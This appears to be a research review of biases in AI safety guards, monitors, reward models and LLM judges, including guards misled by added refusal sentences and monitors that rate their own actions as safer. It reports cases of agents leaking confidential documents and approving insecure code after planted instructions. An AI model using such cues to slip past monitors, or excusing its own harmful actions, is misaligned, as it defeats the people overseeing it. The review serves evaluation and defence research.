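To find out whether guards had learned the association, Feng and colleagues ran a paired edit test on nine guards from six families. They added one sentence of refusal to each harmful reply in the WildGuardTest benchmark and left the rest as it was. They tried three refusals and three control sentences: an unrelated fact, an offer of information and a remark about safety. These are the results with the sentence at the start of the reply:

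| Guard | Recall before the edit | Flip rate, refusals | Flip rate, neutral sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 67.38% | 37.72% | 0.71% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | 74.11% | 21.71% | 4.98% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 75.53% | 15.96% | 5.67% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 64.18% | 18.09% | 4.61% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 62.41% | 6.38% | 4.26% |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | 76.60% | 8.87% | 4.96% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 81.21% | 6.03% | 3.90% |
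| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 71.28% | 5.57% | 5.28% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 64.89% | 4.93% | 3.55% |

WildGuard-7B was trained on WildGuardMix, and the refusals made it miss 56% of the cases it had detected without them. The GuardReasoner models, trained on GR-Train, also did badly. Refusals affected the two Nemotron guards hardly more than neutral sentences did. Both guards were trained on Aegis2 or a dataset derived from it. Aegis2 includes 5,200 synthetic safe replies that vary more in form. Some offer alternatives, explain the danger or change the subject.

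We would expect this ordering if the training data caused the problem, but the guards also differ in their base models and training methods. Training the same base model on both kinds of data would test this better.

Smaller guards were generally more vulnerable than larger ones from the same family. Averaged over two benchmarks and three positions in the reply, the difference was 6 to 7 percentage points in each of three families. In the table, neutral sentences affected small and large guards about equally, so the small ones don't seem to be generally unstable. For Llama Guard 3 8B and Qwen3Guard-8B, the refusals changed only about six more verdicts out of 282 than the neutral sentences did, which is weak evidence that either guard uses a shortcut.

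Refusals also changed verdicts when they came at the end of the reply. On the Aegis2 test set, they gave WildGuard-7B a flip rate of 59.39%. For Llama Guard 3 1B the rate was 39.09%, which is 80% of the harmful replies it had caught. However, the neutral sentences appeared only at the start of replies, so we don't know how many of these verdicts a neutral sentence at the end would also have changed.

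### Is a refusal a source cue?

Refusals became associated with safety because of which models wrote the safe replies. But a guard may be responding to what a refusal means rather than recognising those models, and wrongly classifying any reply that contains a refusal as safe.

Some of the evidence suggests that guards respond to a refusal's meaning and not only its vocabulary. When Feng and colleagues gave WildGuard-7B parts of a refusal, the flip rate rose as the refusal became more complete, from 7.12% to 37.72% for one wording. Words taken from another refusal had no effect when they didn't express refusal by themselves. A guard that only detected the words safety-trained models tend to use would probably respond more to fragments.

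An earlier study of language models as safety judges, *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025), supports the same conclusion. It asked 11 judges which of two replies was safer when one was a copy of the other with an added apology and refusal. The right answer was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic copy by a net 97 percentage points, while Command R preferred the original by 49. A typical chatbot closing offering further help had a much smaller effect, at most 17 points and usually under 10. If the judges had mainly been rewarding text that sounded like a safety-trained chatbot, the closing should have helped more.

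The 97-point figure exaggerates the practical effect, because even a slight preference can decide between two nearly identical replies. When GPT-4 Turbo compared replies from different models and only one reply had the apology, its preference shifted by 15 points. Near-identical pairs help show whether a judge responds to a cue, but comparing replies from different models is more realistic and gives a better estimate of how much the cue distorts its judgments.

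Other evidence points more to a learned association between refusal language and the safe label than to guards simply misreading the reply as a refusal. Five of the guards in the study by Feng and colleagues also classify whether a reply is a refusal. If an added sentence made a guard misread the whole reply, this second verdict should usually change when the verdict on harm does. For WildGuard-7B, it changed in only 62% of those cases, and for Qwen3Guard-8B in 19%. These shares may be a little low, because a reply that the guard had already classified as a refusal couldn't change in this way.

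The refusal is a source cue because it came from one group of models, but the guards probably respond to the refusal itself. If so, training them on harmful replies that contain refusals would weaken the link they have learned between refusal and harmlessness. If they respond to the models' style, the training data would also need harmful replies by safety-trained models and harmless replies by the others. A tester could distinguish these cases by rewriting harmful replies in a safety-trained model's usual style, without any refusal, and checking whether the verdicts change.

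A guard that passes the refusal test may still rely on some other clue to where a text came from. For example, Gemma-2-27B wrote all 5,200 of the synthetic safe replies in Aegis2. A guard trained on them could have learned to treat Gemma's style as safe, and adding refusals wouldn't reveal this.

### Removing the parts of the guard that respond to refusals

Feng and colleagues also tried to repair seven of the guards without retraining them. Their method finds a small set of components responsible for the error and switches them off. These components are attention heads, which move information between tokens, and individual neurons in the layers between those heads.

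The method freezes the guard's weights and learns an on/off switch for every component. It chooses the switches to minimise

The formula adds 10 times the error of the kept components in reproducing good verdicts, the error of the removed components in reproducing the refusal mistakes, and 10 times the share of components removed.

The examples of mistakes were up to 300 cases in which a refusal had changed the guard's verdict. Another 150 ordinary replies, half of them refusals, helped preserve the guard's normal behaviour. After training, the researchers permanently zeroed the removed components, which made up 0.7% to 8.6% of the total, depending on the guard.

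The average flip rate on WildGuardTest fell from 16.39% to 3.44%. This is below the 4.16% that neutral sentences caused in the same seven guards before the repair, so on average little of the effect specific to refusals seems to remain. The two GuardReasoner models had the highest rates after the repair, at 11.70% and 8.51%. Although the training examples had refusals only at the start, the repair also worked when the refusal was in the middle or at the end. On BeaverTails, which the researchers hadn't used to find the components, the average rate fell from 17.00% to 4.00%.

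A guard could also lower its flip rate by flagging more of everything. Average recall on unedited replies rose from 71.63% to 76.70% while F1 fell slightly, so precision fell. Llama Guard 3 1B's false positive rate, calculated from the reported recall and F1, roughly doubled from 5.6% to 12%, so some of its improvement may come from a lower threshold. A lower threshold seems unlikely to explain WildGuard-7B's improvement, because its false positive rate rose only from 2.1% to 3.3% while its flip rate fell from 37.72% to 2.85%. A good test would be to lower the original guard's threshold until its false positive rate matched the repaired guard's, then compare their flip rates.

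In one variant, the researchers removed only neurons from WildGuard-7B. The flip rate for replies with refusals at the start fell to zero, but recall on unedited replies fell to 30.14%, so the flip rate should be read alongside recall.

The guards could still recognise real refusals after the standard repair, though average recall for these refusals fell from 98.88% to 96.89%. This suggests that recognising a refusal and treating it as proof of safety depend on partly different components.

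### Naming a different author

A monitor may also see information about the author outside the text. For example, code review tools often receive the contributor's name and history. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) had eight language models look for vulnerabilities in the same code, with prompts that credited it to different people. The C and C++ samples were 435 vulnerable pieces of code and 435 harmless counterparts.

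When the prompt named a newly hired junior developer instead of a principal security engineer, Mistral Small 3's recall was 23.53 percentage points higher. Its false positive rate was 25.06 points higher, so the gap between the two rates within each source hardly changed. The model flagged more code as vulnerable without getting better at distinguishing vulnerable code from safe code. Most of the other models whose results changed with the named author showed the same pattern.

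Shahriar and colleagues also tested a version with no author. Naming the expert lowered Mistral's recall by 17.53 points relative to that version, while naming the junior developer raised it by 6.00. Most of the difference between the two labels therefore came from the reassuring expert label, which comparing only the two labels would not have shown.

The wording of the descriptions mattered a lot. Another pair, with no mention of security, contrasted a long-time contributor with a newcomer whose earlier work had been inefficient. With this pair, the difference in recall for Llama 3.3 grew from 17.60 points to 45.85.

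An overall difference can hide changes that go in opposite directions. The researchers used McNemar's test, which uses only the items whose verdict changed to check whether one direction is more common than chance would produce. GPT-5.2 found 23 vulnerabilities only when the prompt named the expert, and 5 only when it named the junior developer. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 1,000 tests. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the numbers were 15 and 12, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

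Shahriar and colleagues interpret Claude's result as two opposing effects of similar size. But the models' outputs were not fully deterministic, and random variation between runs would look the same. Comparing the 27 changed verdicts with the number that change between runs with the same author would help distinguish these explanations.

The models were also poor at detecting vulnerable code. In the experiments that varied the code's apparent author, half the test code was vulnerable and precision stayed between 49% and 55%, so a flag was about as reliable as a random guess. A model that can't judge the code has little besides the apparent author to base its answer on, so the author's effect might be smaller where models can judge the code.

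Labels that say whether a person or an AI wrote something can have large effects too. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, asked 556 people and 13 language models to choose between a passage from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* and a GPT-4 version in the same style. Some saw no labels, some saw the correct ones, and some saw them reversed. These are the shares of choices that went to GPT-4's version:

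| Judges | No labels | Correct labels | Reversed labels | Effect of reversing the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| Language models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |

The original labels named Queneau and GPT-4, so the judges could have been reacting to Queneau's fame. But the effect on the models was about as large when the labels identified the author only as a human or an AI. It also persisted when the AI label mentioned an award.

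Reading a judge's explanations won't reliably reveal this kind of bias. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) swapped the source labels on pairs of answers and asked six models to choose the better answer and give a reason. The models tended to prefer answers labelled as human-written over those labelled as AI-written, but in most conditions none of their reasons mentioned the source, and the share that did rarely exceeded 2%.

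### Monitors that rate their own actions

AI agents often check their own work. A coding agent may write a change to a program and then decide whether it is good enough to use. The code appears in one of the agent's own messages, so the conversation shows who wrote it.

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether the apparent source of a bug fix affects how a model rates it. They had models write fixes for real software bugs and rate them from 0 to 10 in three formats. In the baseline, the fix appeared in a user's message in a new conversation. In the "previous-turn" format, it appeared in the model's own earlier message, and the user then asked for a rating. In the "same-turn" format, the model wrote and rated the fix in a single message. Software tests determined which fixes worked.

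On a model's own fixes, the ratings had an AUROC of 0.99 in the baseline, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. The chance that a faulty fix was rated above a working one therefore rose from about 1% in the baseline to 11% in the same-turn format. In the earlier experiment, naming a junior developer mostly made a monitor more suspicious of all code. Here the ratings of faulty fixes rose more than those of working ones, so changing the threshold could not fully correct the problem.

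In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve insecure code that it had written after reading malicious instructions planted in the files. In another, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a confidential document leak as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but as 0 when it had leaked the documents itself earlier. Such extreme changes were rare, but changes in the opposite direction were 5 to 10 times rarer. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an earlier version of the work, reports that models made to click a phishing link rated the click as 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

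In the coding tests, the bias was strongest when the model had actually written the code and the code appeared in its own message. Putting another model's code there usually had much less effect, with an AUROC of 0.99 in both the previous-turn and same-turn formats. Stating in the baseline format that the model had written the code also made little difference.

Developers usually test monitors on a fixed set of examples, most of which the monitor didn't write. Such a test would have shown an AUROC of 0.99 for a format whose real performance was 0.89 or 0.92, and a threshold based on it could be badly wrong. If an agent will check its own work, developers should therefore test it on work it has just produced. Better still, they can copy the action into a new conversation before asking for a verdict, which restores the baseline format.

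Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, found a related effect even with errors that the model hadn't made. Tsui placed the same wrong answer or faulty reasoning either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, and measured how often the model reached the right answer. The "blind spot" is

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with it in the user's message).

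The average blind spot across 14 open models was 64.5%. A model has a blind spot of this size if, for example, it recovers from 60% of the errors in the user's message but only 21.3% of those in its own reply.

Planted errors had a large effect here, while another model's code had little effect in the coding tests, probably because Khullar and colleagues asked for a rating, whereas Tsui let the model continue and checked whether it corrected itself. Adding one word that signals reconsideration cut the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could often correct the error but didn't start to. Tsui found few examples of self-correction in the training data of ordinary chat models, and reduced the blind spot by 76.0% by training on 5,306 such examples.

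Tsui attributes the result to *conversational role*, meaning whether text appears as the user's or the model's, and doesn't claim that the model believes it wrote the error. Moving the text between messages also changes its place in the conversation, so this design can't separate the effect of role from the effect of place.

### Does saying "you wrote this" matter?

Khullar and colleagues found that stating who wrote insecure code typically changed a model's average rating by no more than 0.5 points out of 10. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict this in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, where they found that labels alone clearly affected ratings, even in a new conversation.

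To remove clues from writing style, Chae and colleagues had each of ten models choose 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200, without writing a story. The models then rated selections on a seven-point scale. Each selection appeared twice, once labeled as the judge's own and once as another language model's. Both labels were sometimes false. The "own" label raised the average rating by 0.43 points, and all ten judges gave higher ratings with it. The true source of a selection had no detectable effect, though the researchers had deliberately matched the selections for quality.

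The two results are closer than they look. A seven-point scale spans six points, so 0.43 is about 7% of the range, while 0.5 out of 10 is 5%. Khullar and colleagues call the effect of stated authorship weak compared with the much larger effect of the model's own earlier message. Chae and colleagues compared their effect with zero, and 4,800 ratings were enough to detect a fairly small shift.

The tasks probably explain some of the remaining difference. Whether code is insecure has a more definite answer than whether a set of story ingredients is original, so a label has less room to influence the verdict. *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier version of the work by Marioriyad and colleagues, gives this some support, since swapping "human" and "unknown" labels shifted GPT-4o's choices by 14% for creative writing but 7% for factual answers. Chae and colleagues found a smaller effect on research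 proposals. The "own" label raised the overall rating by 0.196 on a ten-point scale but lowered the feasibility rating by 0.116, so it didn't make the judges more generous about everything. Chae and colleagues did not test tasks with checkable answers, so this explanation remains uncertain.

The effect of changing the apparent source also depends on the model. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test in which Claude models rated transcripts after being told that Claude had written them. The label changed the ratings given by Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 by less than 0.2 points out of 10, but Haiku 4.5 measurably favoured transcripts labelled as Claude's.

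A developer can measure all of these effects in one experiment by independently varying whether the monitor wrote the action, what the prompt says about the author, and whether the action appears in the monitor's own message or the user's. This gives eight conditions. The four in which the monitor wrote the action need new examples for every monitor, while the other four can reuse a fixed set. Actions by different authors may differ in quality, so the developer should compare prompt labels and message positions using the same action, and compare authors only after checking how many of each author's actions were harmful.

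## Testing reward models and LLM judges for preference by author

A guard model or monitor usually judges one text at a time, while reward models and LLM judges (language models prompted to score or compare outputs) often choose the better of two responses. If they favour one author's style regardless of quality, the models trained on their scores will drift towards that style.

### What a reward model learns from pairs

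Each training pair has a preferred and a rejected response to the same prompt. The usual method assumes the *Bradley-Terry model*, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, give it as

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))],

where x is the prompt and r is the reward model's score. If y₁ scores one point higher than y₂, the probability is 73%, whatever the two scores are. For each pair, training lowers the loss

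ln(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(preferred))).

Suppose every pair has one response from model A and one from model B, and people preferred A's response in 90% of pairs. A reward model could ignore the content and give A's responses a fixed bonus. The bonus with the lowest loss is ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20 points, and with it the reward model predicts 90% of the labels correctly. If people always preferred A's response, a larger bonus would always lower the loss. A bonus of 5 points would cut the average loss from 0.69 with no bonus to 0.007, so learning about quality could barely reduce it further.

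A bonus for a particular author cancels out if both responses in a pair come from the same model, because it raises both scores equally. A reward model can't learn to prefer an author from such pairs, although it can still learn to prefer a style that the author uses only some of the time.

Some public datasets have the more dangerous design. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an Intel dataset in which GPT-4 wrote the preferred responses and a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model wrote the rejected ones. UltraFeedback, another popular dataset, uses responses from four of 17 models for each prompt, so authorship is a weaker clue to which response is preferred, though stronger models presumably still win more often.

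### A test with mixed-author pairs

Wang and colleagues tested whether mixing authors makes the trained model less safe. They used *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO still uses the Bradley-Terry formula, but with β × ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) as the score. This measures how much more likely the response has become since training began, scaled by a constant β.

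The researchers trained six small models on pairs for the same 10,000 safety-related prompts, choosing the pairs in different ways. They then sent each model 100 harmful requests and had GPT-4o rate the replies. The last column gives the share of replies that received the worst possible rating, averaged across the six models.

| Preferred response | Rejected response | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
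| Dataset's human-chosen response | Model's own | 56.5% |
| A larger open model's | Model's own | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o's | Model's own | 53.8% |
| Best of a pool from 11 models | Worst of the same pool | 22.2% |
| Best of the model's own | Worst of the model's own | 14.3% |

When GPT-4o's responses were the preferred ones, the training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps. A linear classifier also separated the preferred responses from the rejected ones almost perfectly. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models had learned superficial differences between the responses' authors instead of safety.

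The first three rows are weak evidence because nobody checked that the preferred response was better. A model's own safe reply counted as worse than GPT-4o's because of its source. The last two rows are a fairer comparison, since a reward model chose the best and worst responses in both. All six models gave harmful replies 2 to 15 percentage points more often after training on the mixed pool. With only 100 requests, the smallest differences could be due to chance, but all six models are unlikely to have changed in the same direction by chance.

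Even this comparison doesn't isolate the shortcut, because the pool's responses also differed more from what the model would have written itself, which may make them less useful for training. To look for a specific cue, the researchers took the human-chosen pairs for one model and either matched the two responses in each pair on length, removed odd formatting, or matched them on relevance. Harmful replies went from 51% to 49%, 60% and 53% respectively, so none of these three differences seems to be the main cause. A more direct test would keep both authors but select pairs so that each author's response is the better one half the time. If the trained model then became safer, the link between author and label would be the likely cause.

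### Reward models that overrate particular models

To show that a reward model overrates an author, a tester needs some independent measure of how good the author is. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *CHARM*, used Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes give each model an Elo rating, as in chess, from which its expected win rate against another model is

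P = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400)).

A model rated 70 points below its opponent should win about 40% of the time. The researchers compared such expected rates with those from five reward models, which scored responses to 805 questions. Scores and ratings were strongly correlated overall, but the reward models greatly overrated some small models. The worst case was Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO compared with GPT-4o-mini. The researchers measured the error as

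mismatch = |reward model's win rate − P| / max(P, 1 − P),

and it ranged from 0.16 to 0.64 for the five reward models. If P were 40%, a mismatch of 0.64 would mean that the reward model gave the overrated model a win rate of 78%.

The overrated models had all been through preference training, and the reward models seem to have responded to habits that this training produces. When one reward model labelled pairs of responses by the two models above, emojis appeared 357 times in the preferred responses and 150 times in the rejected ones. Bold text was about 25% more common in the preferred responses. The human votes are an imperfect standard because they involved different prompts and voters may like emojis too. But if voters also overrate this style, the true mismatch is larger than Zhu and colleagues measured.

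In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that five reward models, including the one that led the RewardBench 2 ranking, scored responses higher or lower depending on how closely the style resembled that of particular language models. Removing a single direction from a reward model's activations largely corrected preferences about length, expressions of uncertainty and the order of answers. It didn't correct the preference about model style, which suggests that this preference depends on many features at once.

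Some of the preference may come from the language model that the developer turned into a reward model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models trained on Llama and Gemma base models with identical data and settings still favoured different values. Fein and colleagues also cite Malik and colleagues' finding that reward models rank responses from their own base model's lineage slightly higher on average. Balanced preference data may therefore not be enough to make a reward model neutral between authors.

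An ordinary benchmark can hide a reward model's preference for one author if that author also wrote most of the right answers. RewardBench 2 takes responses from 20 models, and the stronger ones probably supply more than their share of the correct answers. In its factuality section, some responses came from models told to make subtle errors, so a reward model might detect signs of that instruction instead of the errors. A tester can check for a preference by grouping the benchmark's pairs by which model wrote the better answer. If a reward model is right 95% of the time when model A wrote the better answer and 60% when model B did, it probably favours A, unless the second group of pairs is harder.

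### Using a reward model to detect machine text

If reward models favour the style of trained chatbots, they should score machine text above human text. *ReMoDetect* (Lee, Tack and Shin, 2024) found that they do, and proposed using them to detect AI text. The unmodified score from a small OpenAssistant reward model separated GPT-4's stories from human ones with an AUROC of 92.8%, compared with 85.5% for average log-probability and 80.9% for DetectGPT. Three other reward models also scored machine-written stories above human ones.

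The unchanged reward model detected GPT-4's stories well but was much weaker on other kinds of text. Its AUROC averaged 79.0% over stories, news articles and biomedical answers, so the average for the last two must have been about 72%. Average log-probability did slightly better, at 82.1%. At a false positive rate of 1%, the reward model detected only 16.7% of the machine texts.

Lee and colleagues attribute the result to how developers train chatbots. Training for high predicted preference could push a chatbot's scores above those of human writers. But GPT-4's stories could also have scored higher because they were better than the amateurs' stories, and nobody asked people to rate the stories. The reward model may also have been responding to some simple feature of style.

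Fein and colleagues provide some evidence for the third explanation. They tested an OpenAssistant reward model, apparently the same one, on correct and incorrect answers to school mathematics problems. When the answers had similar lengths, the model did no better than chance. When Fein and colleagues made the correct answers wordier, raising the average from 171 words to 477, it usually chose them. A reward model like this could give machine text high scores for being long, regardless of its quality. Several newer reward models penalised wordiness instead, probably because their developers had tried to remove the earlier bias.

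Lee and colleagues then trained the reward model to be a better detector, and their results show how easily the Bradley-Terry loss can teach a model to recognize where text came from. They used pairs of answers to the same questions, always marking ChatGPT's answer as preferred and the human's as rejected. This raised the average AUROC on GPT-4's text from 79.0% to 90.5%. They then added a penalty for changing the scores of older training examples and included human texts that a model had partly rewritten, ranked between the other two kinds. These changes raised the average to 97.9%. The finished detector also reached 98.6% on text by Claude 3 Opus, which it had not seen in training. If a developer carelessly collected preference pairs with the same pattern, the resulting reward model would be much the same detector.

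### LLM judges and machine-written text

Judges can prefer machine-written text even when their task is to choose something other than text. In *AI AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) gave language models two descriptions of the same product, one by a person and one by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and asked which product to buy. In a second experiment, the models chose between two abstracts of a scientific paper for a literature review. Research assistants faced the same choices without knowing who had written each text. The table shows how often each judge chose the machine's version, excluding invalid answers and "no preference".

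| Machine-written text | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama-3-70b | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions by GPT-3.5 | 62% | 74% | 64% | 34% |
| Product descriptions by GPT-4 | 88% | 89% | 89% | 30% |
| Abstracts by GPT-3.5 | 60% | 52% | 54% | 53% |
| Abstracts by GPT-4 | 77% | 70% | 82% | 65% |

The models' choices are hard to interpret without the human ones. GPT-4 chose its own abstracts 77% of the time, but people also chose them 65% of the time, so most of the preference may be deserved. Laurito and colleagues call the result for abstracts inconclusive. The result for products is much clearer, because GPT-4 chose its own descriptions 88% of the time and people chose them 30% of the time. The human sample was small and consisted of assistants instead of real shoppers, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 58 points.

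The true preferences may be stronger than those measured. GPT-4 chose the product listed first in about 75% of comparisons. The researchers showed every pair in both orders, which stops this bias from favouring human or machine text but pulls the results towards 50%. For example, a judge that picks the first option 80% of the time regardless of content, and the machine text in 90% of the remaining cases, will choose machine text only 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58% of the time.

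The judges weren't simply favouring themselves. GPT-3.5 chose GPT-4's product descriptions more often than its own, at 89% against 74%.

In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how LLM judges' preference for machine-written text depends on how much it differs from the human text. Nine fairly small language models compared human and machine summaries of the same articles, with each summary about 100 words long. The researchers measured how many words and phrases the two summaries shared, and counted a preference only if the judge chose the same summary regardless of which came first. The judges rarely chose the human summary. For all but the smallest, the preference for machine summaries grew as the overlap fell.

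Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because a judge has little basis for choosing consistently between two nearly identical summaries. When the overlap score was above 0.5, one judge, Mistral 7B, chose the machine summary less than 25% of the time, and most of its other verdicts were ties. The researchers produced many of these similar summaries by asking a model to rephrase the human summary while keeping its long phrases. Judges showed little preference for these rephrased summaries even though a machine had written them, so a machine's involvement isn't enough to make a judge prefer a summary. The judges must have been responding to wording or to the choice of what to include. The researchers didn't compare these results with human judgments, so we can't tell how often the machine summaries were better.

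The preference could affect people's careers. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés from before chatbots were common and had language models write new versions. The models favoured their own versions over the human ones, with a measured bias of 67% to 82% in most cases after controls for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés. When models compared their own résumés with another model's, DeepSeek-V3 strongly favoured its own over Llama's, while GPT-4o had no consistent preference. In the product experiment, too, the large gap was between machine and human text.

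### Does a judge favour its own answers because they are better?

A good model will often be right to prefer its own answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, express the problem in Bradley-Terry terms. Let δ be how much better the judge's own answer is, and b the judge's bias towards it. The judge then chooses its own answer with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(δ + b))).

If δ is 0.5 and b is zero, this is 62%. It is also 62% if the answers are equally good and the judge's bias, b, is 0.5. Researchers can estimate only the sum of δ and b from the judge's choices, so they need another way to estimate δ.

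Chen and colleagues estimated δ from the combined verdict of three other language models, which they called the "gold" panel. They defined bias as the rate at which a judge chose its own answers minus the rate at which the panel chose them. For example, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct chose its own answers over those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 52.3% of the time, while the panel chose Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen was if anything slightly biased against its own answers. Comparing the two judges only with each other would suggest a slight bias in Qwen's favour, because the Llama model chose Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time.

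Small models had much larger biases by this measure. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters had a bias of 41.7 percentage points, compared with 2.1 points for one with 14 billion. However, an incompetent judge can score high on this measure without preferring its own answers. A judge that chooses at random picks its own answers half the time, so if those answers deserve to win 5% of the time, its measured bias is 45 points. This could explain most of the smallest model's result.

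The gold panel agreed with people on 74% of 100 pairs, which is reasonable for comparing two language models. But the panel would be a poor standard for comparing machine text with human text, because its members may have the same preference for machine text that the test is meant to detect.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used only pairs of answers that should be about equal in quality, so it did not need to estimate the quality difference, δ. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers by 20 other models, and the researchers kept pairs whose average scores differed by at most 0.25 out of 10. They also checked that each judge could recognise much better answers. They measured a judge's bias as the share of pairs in which it chose its own answer in both presentation orders, minus a baseline from pairs written by other models.

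Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%. If these figures measure self-preference, most of the models did not show it.

The baseline doesn't remove the effect of general preferences for a style, although Yang and colleagues say it does. It corrects for judges that follow the order of the answers. The baseline is the rate at which the judge chooses a designated answer from another pair in both orders. Either answer can be the designated one, so the baseline is on average half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, and it contains no information about which style the judge likes. If every judge liked LongCat's style, LongCat would appear to favour itself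 even if it treated its own answers exactly as the other judges did.

The remedy is a fully crossed design, in which every judge rates every author. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used this design with four model families and 9,312 judgments. No model rated its own text, so the study measures *family preference*, which is a preference for text by a related model. A response scored 1 if the judge chose it in both presentation orders, 0 if the judge rejected it in both, and 0.5 if the verdict changed with the order.

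The Qwen judge gave Qwen's responses an average of 0.620 and the other families' responses an average of 0.460. The difference of 16.0 points looks like strong favouritism. But the other three judges also liked Qwen's responses, giving them 0.544. If we keep the responses the same and change only the judge, the difference is

0.620 − 0.544 = 0.076,

or 7.6 points. Slightly more than half of the apparent bias was due to Qwen's responses being better, at least in the opinion of the panel. The same adjustment has different effects on the other families:

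| Family | Own judge's average for its responses | Other judges' average for them | Apparent bias | Bias after adjusting for quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.620 | 0.544 | 16.0 points | 7.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.542 | 0.509 | 5.6 points | 3.4 points |
| Gemma 2 | 0.543 | 0.459 | 5.7 points | 8.4 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.497 | 0.421 | −0.4 points | 7.6 points |

The Yi judge looked unbiased only because Yi's responses were weak. It rated them about the same as other families' responses, while the other judges rated them well below average. The average bias over the four families is 6.7 points with or without the adjustment for quality, because quality in this design is relative and the adjustments cancel out. The unadjusted average was therefore correct, but the unadjusted estimates for individual families were badly wrong.

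The judges still preferred text from related models after the researchers controlled for length, similarity of style and the verdicts of two human annotators. The human control is fairly weak, since the annotators agreed on only two-thirds of the items. Predictability may explain some of the preference. The judges gave each token a typical probability of about 0.50 in text from related models (a perplexity of about 2) and 0.25 in text from unrelated models (a perplexity of about 4). Controlling for this difference reduced the estimated effect by 61%. That reduction doesn't prove that judges reward predictability, because some other shared trait could make the text both more predictable and more appealing.

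Crossing judges with authors can't show whether a judge's remaining preference for its own family is a mistake. The judge may reward traits that are common in its family's writing. If Gemma judges score short answers higher and Gemma models write short answers, the result will look like family preference, even if the judges reward short answers from every author. To tell whether this is a mistake, we would need to know whether short answers are better.

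Mathematics and coding problems can help test whether a judge unfairly favors its own answers, because a program can check which answers are correct. Suppose a judge compares its own answers with another model's on 200 problems that exactly one of them got right. The judge chooses its own answer on 126 of the 140 problems it got right, and on 15 of the 60 that the other model got right. Overall, it chooses its own answer 70.5% of the time, which is close to the 70% of problems it got right. But it rejects 25% of the other model's correct answers and only 10% of its own, a difference that the overall rate doesn't show.

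Even this imbalance might not be a response to authorship. A model that made an error while solving a problem may make the same error when judging answers to it. The tester can check for this by putting the same error in a third model's answer and seeing whether the judge misses it there too. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used verifiable tasks and found that some self-preference reflects better answers.

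Quality therefore explains much of the raw self-preference effect, and sometimes all of it, as critics of the early studies argued. The crossed study is the best evidence that some preference remains after accounting for quality, but its four model families date from 2024 and it used only open-ended questions. Style seems to account for part of the remaining preference. When Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in the same style, the measured bias of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. None of these studies measured whether judges overlook harm in text by related models, which matters most for a monitor.

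### What happens when these scores train a model

A small bias in a judge can have a large effect on a model trained with its scores. Wang and colleagues give the standard objective for training with a reward model, which is to maximise

average reward − β × (divergence from the original model),

where a smaller β lets the model change more. The ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(reward / β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the reward model gives the same bonus to everything the model writes, the rescaling cancels it and training is unaffected. The trouble comes from bonuses for a style that the model uses only sometimes.

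For example, suppose 10% of a model's responses use bold text and emojis, and the reward model scores them half a point higher even though they are no better than the rest. In a single comparison between otherwise equal responses, this raises the chance of preferring the decorated one only from 50% to 62%. But if β is 0.1, the ideal solution multiplies the odds of writing in this style by e^5, or about 148, and the share of such responses rises from 10% to 94%. Real training usually stops short of the ideal solution, but it also increases their share.

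Reward models and LLM judges can favor features that people don't like. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared responses with versions altered to exaggerate one feature. The models and judges preferred the more structured version 89.5% of the time and the wordier one 60.1%. For vagueness and jargon, their preferences differed from people's in more than half of cases.

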